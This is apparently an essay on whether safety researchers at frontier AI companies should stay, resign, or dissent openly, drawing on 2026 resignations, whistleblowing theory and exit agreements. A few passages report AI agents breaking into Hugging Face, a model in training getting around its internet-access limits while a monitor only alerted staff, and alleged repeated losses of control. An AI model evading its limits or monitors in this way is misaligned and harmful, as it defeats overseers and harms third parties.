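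The commenter also expects much of the benefit of staying to come later. Another comment in the thread said that a strike at that time would only get people fired, but that "in a year or two perhaps it could accomplish something". Events partly supported this in July 2026, when more than a thousand people still working at the companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", though it did not demand that any employer pause.

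### A careful company at the front

A company that builds the best models can influence how its competitors behave and what governments require. Carlsmith's examples are setting good industry practices for testing dangerous models, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He thinks the value of such actions outweighs the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, although he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison can mislead unless one also imagines what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

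Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks it works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, X, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Published safety techniques can spread too, because rivals are free to adopt them.

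Competition for scarce staff could plausibly improve safety in this way, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A lead therefore increases both the benefit and the harm, and someone has to judge which is growing faster.

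If candidates can influence rival companies by explaining why they chose Anthropic, staff who leave Anthropic can presumably influence it by explaining their reasons too. The hiring mechanism is therefore a reason to support the leadership only as long as the company keeps the practices that attracted people to it.

This argument depends more than the others on trusting the leadership, because a lead helps safety only if the people who hold it use it for that purpose. Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would be very costly for its business. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. A researcher who doubts the leaders' candour has little reason to rely on that promise, and so little reason to want them in the lead.

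How much a careful company can achieve also depends on how hard AI safety is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic could manage if safety mainly takes competent operations and sincere concern, but if the problem is much harder, the outlook is grim whoever leads.

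Some security specialists read recent incidents in a way that fits the more hopeful possibility. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who says that AI systems' break-ins so far have "generally been security incidents". Better security practice can address such incidents. But Dinaburg does not predict that later failures will be of the same kind, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is not clearly on track is about systems more powerful than today's.

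### Keeping the staff together

While the replaceability argument is about who fills one post, another argument for staying is about the whole company's place in the AI race. If many skilled people leave at once, the company may fall behind a less careful rival. On this view, staff who think their leader is better than the likely successor should stay together, even if they have doubts about the leader.

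Stanciuc describes a similar fear across the industry in 2026, where people believe they cannot stop alone because "stopping hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". Anthropic has argued similarly against pausing on its own. According to a news article quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes's (2026) commentary on Amodei's essay, Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

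As with the OpenAI letter, the argument is much stronger for the group than for any one member, and a researcher who stays for this reason alone probably overestimates their own effect. The argument also gives staff a reason to agree on what they want before they promise to stay. If their unity keeps the company in front, they can ask for something in exchange, such as the guarantee of an independent board that Leopold Aschenbrenner found missing from the OpenAI letter.

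Keeping so many careful people in one place also creates safety risks. Carlsmith considers the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, which could lead to groupthink, make people less willing to criticise the company, and leave the field exposed if it fails. He calls this "a real concern" and accepts making it worse because he thinks Anthropic is the best place to do his particular job. Anyone who argues that staff should stay together for safety's sake has to show that splitting up would help a worse company more than it would help governments, non-profits and other careful employers.

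### The chief executive's version

Leaders use lesser-evil reasoning about their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that not building AI would deny people its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer is to build it carefully. His follow-up essay claims that a company run this way could leave the world at less risk than it would face without the company. This closely resembles the staff's argument, except that here the company, rather than the employee, takes part in something dangerous to prevent something worse.

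Amodei's argument goes beyond lesser-evil reasoning, because he also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Carlsmith denies that such benefits currently justify developing superintelligence. The two can therefore agree that Anthropic should keep working but disagree about what it should do if every rival stopped.

The comparison with authoritarian states also gives staff little reason to prefer one American company to another, since a researcher at OpenAI or xAI could make the same comparison. To justify backing Amodei in particular, staff have to compare Anthropic with the company that would take its place, which might well be another American one.

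Amodei does try to create a third option. His September essay proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the embedded evaluators. Amodei says that "pacing" would not mean halting the training of models, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

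Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disputes this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. If he is right, Amodei rules out the best option too early, and so do staff who back Amodei because they believe a pause is impossible.

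A leader's judgement that rivals are worse also needs more checking than an employee's, because the leader gains more from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Staff therefore have reason to test a leader's claim that rivals are worse before they rely on it, though this does not show that Amodei is insincere.

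### A calculation with invented numbers

A researcher deciding whether to stay has to compare what would happen if they stayed with what would happen if they left. A small calculation can help keep the parts of this comparison separate. The numbers below are invented, and the units of risk are arbitrary.

Suppose a researcher who stays removes 5 units of risk through safety work and adds 1 by speeding the company up, for a net reduction of 4. If the researcher leaves, a replacement removes 3 units and adds none, and the researcher removes another 1.5 by working outside the company. Leaving then reduces risk by 4.5 units, 0.5 more than staying.

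The safety post alone favors staying, because the researcher removes 2 units more than the replacement would. But staying also adds 1 unit, because the researcher speeds the company up, and it gives up outside work that would have removed 1.5. Together these come to 2.5 units, so leaving is better overall.

If the company could not find a replacement, leaving would reduce risk by only the 1.5 units from outside work, and staying would be 2.5 units better.

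| Who fills the post | Reduction if the researcher stays | Reduction if the researcher leaves | Staying compared with leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement who removes 3 and adds none | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 0.5 worse |
| Nobody | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 better |
| A replacement who removes 3 and adds 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 0.5 better |

Whether the researcher should stay depends on r, the net amount of risk that a replacement would remove. The advantage of staying is 4 − (r + 1.5), or 2.5 − r, so the researcher should stay if r is below 2.5 and leave if it is above. If the company might not fill the post, and p is the probability that it would hire the replacement who removes 3 units, the expected advantage of staying is 2.5 − 3p. Staying is then better if p is below five-sixths, so even a one-in-five chance of an empty post would be enough to favor staying.

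The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on assuming that the replacement would not speed the company up. A less careful newcomer, like the one the forum commenter imagined, might speed it up as much as the researcher did, or more. In that case leaving would not slow the company down, so assuming a less careful replacement also strengthens the case for staying.

With margins this small, other inputs can also change which option is better. If the outside work removed 0.9 units instead of 1.5, staying would be slightly better even in the first row. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic was about what else he could have done, and that finding better work elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave. A researcher who has never seriously looked for outside work has no good estimate of its value, and may be treating it as zero.

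### The cost of strengthening the leader

The calculation omits how backing a leader affects that leader's power. If a researcher's support makes it harder for directors, regulators or colleagues to check the leader, that support may increase risk even while the researcher's own work reduces it.

Staff can strengthen leaders they distrust by lending the company their reputations. Carlsmith worries that when people known for their concern about AI join a company, outsiders will read it as a stronger endorsement than it is and place "wrongful amounts of trust" in the company. A legislator might accept a chief executive's assurances more easily because respected critics work there. Staff can also strengthen leaders because the company depends on its employees, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman.

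The danger is greater where few other checks exist. In a newsletter about the same article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. He writes that bank supervisors are effective because serious government penalties back them. While Anthropic's arrangement remains voluntary, staff are among the few people who could penalize the company for withdrawing. They would have trouble doing so if the leadership knew they would stay regardless. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation to require evaluators, audits and limits on speed, and a researcher can support such a law without supporting any chief executive.

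In the calculation, let c be the extra risk from strengthening the leader by staying. Staying remains better until c exceeds 2.5 if nobody would fill the post, but only until it exceeds 0.5 if a replacement would remove 3 units of risk and add 1. Nobody can measure c precisely, and it varies greatly between people and moments. It is probably close to zero for a little-known researcher in an ordinary week, but it could outweigh years of safety work for a famous sceptic who endorses a chief executive while the board is deciding whether to dismiss that person.

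Carlsmith took some steps to limit this drawback. Before he started at Anthropic, he published his disagreements with the company and said he would not feel obliged to defend its conduct. He and the company also agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. In March 2026 he published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, with a note that he was speaking for himself, not his employer. He intends to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. These steps make outsiders less likely to mistake his presence for full approval, though the company still gains from his work.

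## The case for leaving

Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, shares many of Carlsmith's fears but left in late August 2026. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the trap that many safety researchers feel they are in. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

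Several people left frontier AI companies in the second half of 2026 and published their reasons. They agree that the companies are taking too much risk, but they reject different parts of the argument for staying. Jacob Coxon thinks the companies could agree to slow down. Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic judges its rivals too harshly. Benton wants outsiders to check the companies, and David Robinson found that OpenAI's culture left staff little chance to change the company from inside.

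### Refusing to race

In seven posts announcing his resignation on September 8, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". A company that reasons this way speeds up, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Without denying that some rivals are careless, Coxon objected that trying to solve alignment at racing speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought a better one might exist. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and he believed the shock had made agreements between American companies more realistic. He added that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing it might take a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities.

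His case therefore depends on how likely an agreement is. A colleague who shared all his fears but thought an agreement was hopeless could still decide to stay.

Coxon was not a safety researcher but worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Accounts differ on how long he was at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suggests three years, but Coxon's own posts give that figure for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Mills (2026), who interviewed him for *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His warning about Anthropic is a forecast that competitive pressure would lead it to do so.

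Zarkesh had longer to watch the company, from October 2024 until about the end of August 2026, and led a team that built infrastructure for its researchers. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that the damage has already begun. People who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have a strong reason to keep it ahead, and they can then justify weakening safety principles to do so. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to research AI capabilities at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also gave up its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

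Zarkesh's second charge is that this belief hinders cooperation. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by distrusting its rivals, which gives it an incentive to keep distrusting them. Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies usually guard these figures because they show how fast their models are improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", a step towards a shared way of measuring and limiting progress, and worries that Anthropic will find reasons not to trust it. But Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may favour this measure out of self-interest, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

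Outsiders can check Zarkesh's history of Anthropic's policies against the company's published documents, but they cannot easily check the larger claim that Anthropic has significantly sped up the race, because that depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Coxon gives some support to the charge of excessive distrust, having told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". But both accounts come from people who chose to leave, and colleagues who thought the distrust was justified had less reason to write about it.

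### Looking for pressure from outside

Benton thinks the main obstacle to slowing down is a lack of political will, which the public will not provide while it cannot see what the companies are doing. A company could lose control of its systems, he writes, "without the public ever knowing". He therefore left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He wants companies to disclose how quickly their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum standards for their safety plans and let outsiders verify that they do.

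Benton's case for leaving is as much about his new job as about protest. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which he thinks would change the companies' incentives. If he succeeds, his new work could affect the whole industry, whereas his old work mainly affected one company.

Robinson came to a similar view of outside pressure after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety team's work on transparency. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he was the main drafter of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*.

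Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture. The company releases products, looks for problems and then fixes them, a method it calls "iterative deployment". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough backup and slow planning that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

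An incident he described illustrates the complaint. After OpenAI had tightened its security following the Hugging Face attack, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

"Perhaps I should have stayed and fought", Robinson wrote, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company. Unlike Benton, he thinks the debate must go beyond specific rules and laws. He had overseen the kind of safety report that a law might require, and he still thought OpenAI was not taking enough care.

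OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved the launch of its Astra model that same week after the model failed internal safety tests. This supports OpenAI's reply and is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety. But it only partly answers Robinson's complaint, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and cancelling a launch does not protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing.

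### Two earlier departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, a few months after Altman's return. thezvi's *OpenAI*, a blog post about that spring's departures, reproduces Leike's resignation statement in full. Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI "would be the best place in the world to do this research", but that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

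Leike's complaint counts against the argument that safety researchers should stay to work with the strongest models. Working at a company with such models is of little use to researchers who cannot get computing time to study them. OpenAI had publicly promised his team, Superalignment, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023.

Kokotajlo's reason was closer to plain distrust. He resigned after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He later told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks had faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, staff who stayed also did less to inform outsiders than defenders of staying hope.

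### What the company loses

The simplest effect of a resignation is that the company loses someone's labour. This favours leaving most clearly for people like Coxon and Zarkesh, whose work helped make models more capable or researchers more productive. For Benton, Robinson and Leike it counts against leaving, since the company lost their safety work. To justify leaving, they need to show that they can do as much good elsewhere, or that the company was making little use of their work.

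One person's labour rarely matters much to a company with thousands of employees. In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, Clark (2021) studied American officials who faced a similar choice in President Trump's first administration. More than a hundred resigned on principle, many of them together. Clark finds that joint action was most powerful when a group of senior officials threatened to resign to deter an abuse. OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together in November 2023 to bring a leader back, but safety staff have mostly left one at a time. Kokotajlo told Fortune that the departures from OpenAI were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

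A company can also lose legitimacy when staff leave. Clark quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who warned after the 2016 election that agreeing to serve would be "a legitimizing act" for the new administration. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes thought that accepting a political appointment was an act of affiliation in a way that holding a career post was not. By analogy, the head of a well-known safety team can take away more credibility by leaving than an engineer unknown outside the company.

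Some observers welcomed the OpenAI departures of 2024. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter whom thezvi quotes, argued that the alignment staff had already been powerless to change the company's direction, that their exits at least made this visible, and that "it's good that OpenAI loses its pretense". On this view, leaving does more good when safety staff have little influence, because their presence makes the company look safer without doing much to protect the public.

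But companies can replace lost credibility. A few weeks before Robinson's essay appeared, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had joined OpenAI's board. Robinson quoted Christiano's warning of a real near-term risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control. Readers could take Christiano's presence on the board as a sign that OpenAI was listening, or they could take his warning as support for Robinson.

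### How much outsiders can learn from an exit

Leaving can make a warning easier to believe. Some critics dismiss the companies' talk of danger as advertising, since it makes their products sound powerful. An employee who gives something up by resigning is harder to dismiss. Economists call such an act a costly signal, one that people would seldom send unless they meant it. Coxon, who left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, told Mills that he had nothing left to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

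How far an exit should change an outsider's mind depends on how much likelier it is when the company is careless than when it is careful. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(exit if careless) / P(exit if careful)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company is dangerously careless. Suppose also that in any year, a given safety researcher has a 5 percent chance of resigning with a public warning if the company is careless, and a 0.5 percent chance if it is careful. These figures are all invented. If a researcher the outsider picked in advance then resigns with a warning, the odds that the company is careless rise tenfold, to 10 to 4, or about 71 percent.

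An outsider learns less from a resignation when leaving is easy. Suppose the researcher is rich, tired and ready to go anyway, so that the chance of a resignation with a warning is 2.5 percent even at a careful company. The odds that the company is careless then only double, and the outsider should put the chance of carelessness at 33 percent. Many readers treated Robinson's essay roughly this way. 凤凰网 describes online comments demanding that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Others replied that people without money seldom dare to speak, and that having money does not make a warning false. Both sides have a point, since wealth makes it easier to resign with a warning but does not determine whether the warning is true.

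Outsiders also usually hear about whichever researcher happens to leave, rather than following one they picked in advance. With 200 safety researchers, the chance that at least one resigns with a warning in a given year is about 63 percent at the careful company and nearly 100 percent at the careless one. News of such a resignation should therefore raise an outsider's estimate that the company is careless only from 20 to about 28 percent.

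It therefore matters who leaves. Matias (2026), an outside researcher who knows Robinson, called him one of the "most pragmatic people I know" and wrote that people should take notice when he decides a problem cannot be solved from the inside. Someone who trusted that description before October 2026 had good reason to be moved by the resignation, but most readers were hearing about Robinson for the first time, and from a friend of his.

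The silence of those who stay is also evidence, but it is hard to interpret. The lesser-evil argument keeps worried people at work, so 199 quiet researchers are less reassuring than they would be if worried staff always spoke up. In 2024 OpenAI also had departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it. When William Saunders was asked at the time why he had quit, he answered "no comment".

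### Why Coxon's resignation had more force

Coxon's colleagues responded publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger's reply, "Jacob is correct here", and Samuel Marks's statement that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both still worked at Anthropic, so nobody could attribute their warnings to a wish to justify quitting. Benton, who had already left, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". He also vouched for the sincerity of Hubinger, his former manager, writing that Hubinger's work on AI risk went back nearly ten years, to well before language models were a way to get rich.

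Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about leaving. Their agreement made it much harder to treat him as an outlier, which was a real risk because he had been at the company for only four months. It also showed that staff could stay while still afraid. An outsider can take their words as strong evidence that people inside the company are afraid, but that doesn't settle whether those people should resign.

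Coxon's posts also reached far more people than earlier resignations had. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the view counts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Leike's statement drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million by September 13, about 28 times Leike's. These figures may count the same reader more than once.

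The colleagues' agreement probably helped, but it is unclear from the figures how much. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. By September 2026, most Americans in several polls opposed new data centres near them, so the public was more willing to hear criticism of AI companies than it had been in 2024. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

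Coxon's resignation quickly drew a political response. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published his plan to pace AI development rather than halt it. By accepting most of a critic's warning, a leader can relieve much of the pressure it creates without accepting the critic's conclusion.

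### Leaving publicly or quietly

Government officials faced the choice between public and quiet resignation long before AI researchers did. Weisband and Franck's *Resignation in protest* (1975) treats this choice in American public life as a conflict between "loyalty to team and loyalty to conscience". Later writers have used individual cases to ask what makes a resignation count.

Abramson (2021), in *Political Resignations*, proposes four tests: whether the person left early enough to change events, what they gave up, what followed, and why they did it. He contrasts officials who resigned over a specific order with members of Trump's cabinet who left in the administration's last days, when they had little to lose. Coxon does well on the first two tests. According to Clark, Wittes thought resignations in response to illegal orders far more powerful than resignations in anticipation of abuse.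 Coxon does less well by that standard, because he left over what he expected to happen.

A quiet exit can still work if its timing makes the reason clear. Nora Dannehy, a senior aide on a Justice Department investigation, resigned without a public explanation after coming under pressure to help finish a report before the 2020 election. Abramson credits her with helping to keep the investigation from being used in the campaign. Readers could guess her reason because they knew about the deadline. Outsiders seldom know what an AI researcher was asked to do just before leaving, so they are likely to learn very little from a quiet exit.

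Public exits can also prompt other people to leave or speak out. The Intercept (2017) reports that George Kenney's public resignation from the State Department shocked Washington, and that three more young diplomats then resigned. Such waves are rare. Apart from the Watergate resignations, the previous wave of resignations on principle had been over the invasion of Cambodia, about two decades earlier. Coxon's resignation had a smaller effect. Benton had already left and planned to explain himself eventually, but wrote that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now".

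### Whether leaving removes the most careful people

The main objection to leaving is that it makes the company worse, because, as Hirschman feared, the people who care most go first. Abramson raises a related concern about officials, that a conscientious resignation may be ethical but still unwise if it hands power to "a less scrupulous successor". During Watergate, the attorney general and his deputy lost their posts after refusing to fire the special prosecutor, and President Nixon found a third official who would do it.

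OpenAI's experience in 2024 gives the reply some support. Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team almost as soon as Leike and Sutskever left, according to Lawfare, so the team lost the chance to do whatever it might still have achieved under pressure.

People who left can answer that the company was already wasting much of what it lost when they went. Leike's team was short of computing power before he resigned, and Robinson's colleagues were too busy with launches to consider large changes. This answer is convincing only for staff who have tried to use their influence and failed, not for someone who runs a test whose results executives still act on. A tired researcher may also decide too quickly that nobody is listening.

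Benton's better answer is that careful people are still useful after they leave. If an outside evaluator can find problems at several companies and report them freely, the loss to one safety team may be worth it. That depends on how much access the evaluator has and whether the company hires a competent replacement.

Each public resignation may also make it harder for other careful people to get hired, including those who would have stayed. Tristan Wegner, another commenter in thezvi's collection, raised a similar worry about a proposal to pay the legal fees of former OpenAI safety staff who broke their secrecy agreements. Wegner thought the payments might help safety at first but would make companies less willing to hire people who openly worry about AI.

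Neither Leike nor Coxon told everyone else to leave too. Leike ended by telling OpenAI's remaining staff that he was counting on them to change its culture. Coxon asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". They could call for different conditions without resigning.

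## The case for staying and dissenting openly

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's warning, and both kept their jobs at Anthropic. Defenders of open dissent reject the fourth premise of the lesser-evil argument, that no third option is better than backing the leader. A researcher who dissents openly keeps the access and current knowledge that leavers lose, and does not let the company treat their presence as approval. The main risk is that the company dismisses the researcher, who would then be out anyway, at a time the company chose.

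A researcher's dissent can range from stating an opinion under their own name, to signing a joint letter, to disclosing facts that the company has kept from people who could act on them. Only disclosure is whistleblowing in the strict sense, and philosophers have examined it more closely than the other forms.

### When an employee may blow the whistle, and when they must

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, set out the best-known conditions in the early 1980s, while writing about the engineers who knew that the fuel tank of Ford's Pinto car was dangerous. He held that an employee may go public if three conditions are met:

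1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, going as far as the board if necessary.

Going public becomes a duty only if two more conditions are met:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
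5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

Michael Davis argued in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that this theory fits real whistleblowers badly. Many people we admire for speaking out prevented no harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, testified about their faults after the shuttle had exploded. Other whistleblowers expose deceptions that injure nobody. And if the duty is simply to prevent harm, it is odd for it to fall on people who must give up their careers to fulfil it, since we rarely ask that much of bystanders.

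Davis replied that whistleblowers have a duty to speak because they are complicit in the wrong, not bystanders to it. On his account, employees must reveal what they know, to the public or to someone who can act for it, if they learned it through their work and belong to the organisation voluntarily. The duty also depends on their having a justified and true belief that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak. Since whistleblowers who meet these conditions speak in order to stop taking part, speaking can be a duty even if nobody listens.

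### A danger that has not happened and may break no law

De George's first condition is about harm that a company *will* do. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction is compatible with thinking that it probably won't happen. But few people would tell an engineer to keep quiet about a bridge with a one-in-ten chance of collapse, so the condition can reasonably cover serious risks as well as nearly certain harms.

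The evidence condition is harder to meet. A car engineer can produce crash test results, while a researcher who fears superintelligence has some experiments and a chain of argument, and experts who know both still disagree. Particular failures are easier to document, such as a skipped safety test or a monitoring system that did not shut a model down. De George's duty therefore applies more readily to specific lapses than to a general forecast of catastrophe.

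De George's last condition gives strange results when the stakes are this high. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a disclosure would lower it by one part in a thousand, to 9.99 percent. In a world of eight billion people, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which would justify sacrificing almost any career. But this result depends on the assumed reduction of one part in a thousand, and nobody can estimate the real figure. De George also required good reason to believe that the changes will happen, which a researcher with a tiny chance of success doesn't have. On his theory, that researcher may go public but has no duty to.

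Davis's theory is easier to apply to harm that has not yet happened, because putting people at grave risk without their consent can itself be a serious wrong, even when it is legal. It is less clear how safety staff contribute to that wrong. A researcher who makes models more capable plainly contributes, while one who tests them for dangerous behaviour can say that the work reduces the danger. But a tester whose warnings executives ignore may contribute by making the company look careful.

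Davis's duty is also limited to what people learn through their work. Anyone can read the published arguments that AI might kill everyone, so repeating them reveals nothing. But the staff's private opinions of their employer's precautions are inside knowledge, so Marks told outsiders something they could not have looked up when he wrote that concern rises with seniority.

A danger that seems lawful when an employee notices it may also become the subject of a lawsuit a few months later. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control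 of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on his claims yet. He relies on general state laws, including the one on unfair business practices, and an engineer who spotted the weakness in June could hardly have known that those laws might apply. Under both theories, that engineer could have acted without settling the legal question.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

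Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude them from the sales at which staff turned that stake into cash. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the terms that month.

The agreements undermined a common plan among worried staff to keep quiet while employed and speak after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he put nearly $2 million at risk, and media coverage rather than the law made the company back down. OpenAI then said it would not take back vested equity and released former staff from the promise. Altman said he had not known about the equity clause. According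 to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers also complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them, since those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

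1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
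4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth commitment follows the same order as De George's conditions, with internal channels first and going public last. None of the four commitments is about who should run a company or how fast it should build AI. Someone who had wanted Altman reinstated in November 2023 could sign the letter without contradiction, because its commitments would strengthen critics under any chief executive.

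The list of signatures shows how exposed current staff felt. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. Of the seven named signers, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was criticising the industry while working at one of the companies concerned.

### A letter that chief executives also signed

Two years later, far more people were willing to give their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement, lists 1,171 signatories on its website, slightly fewer than Nolan reported. By one count, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. The signers warned that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated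 AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement asking the US for a way to pace AI, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies officially endorsed it. If dissent means taking a position that leaders would prefer their staff not take, signing was not dissent at either company. Outsiders can also learn little from a signature about how strongly the signer feels, because signing carried so little risk.

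The wording even supports part of the lesser-evil argument. The signers wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". A chief executive can quote that sentence when staff ask why their company will not slow down first.

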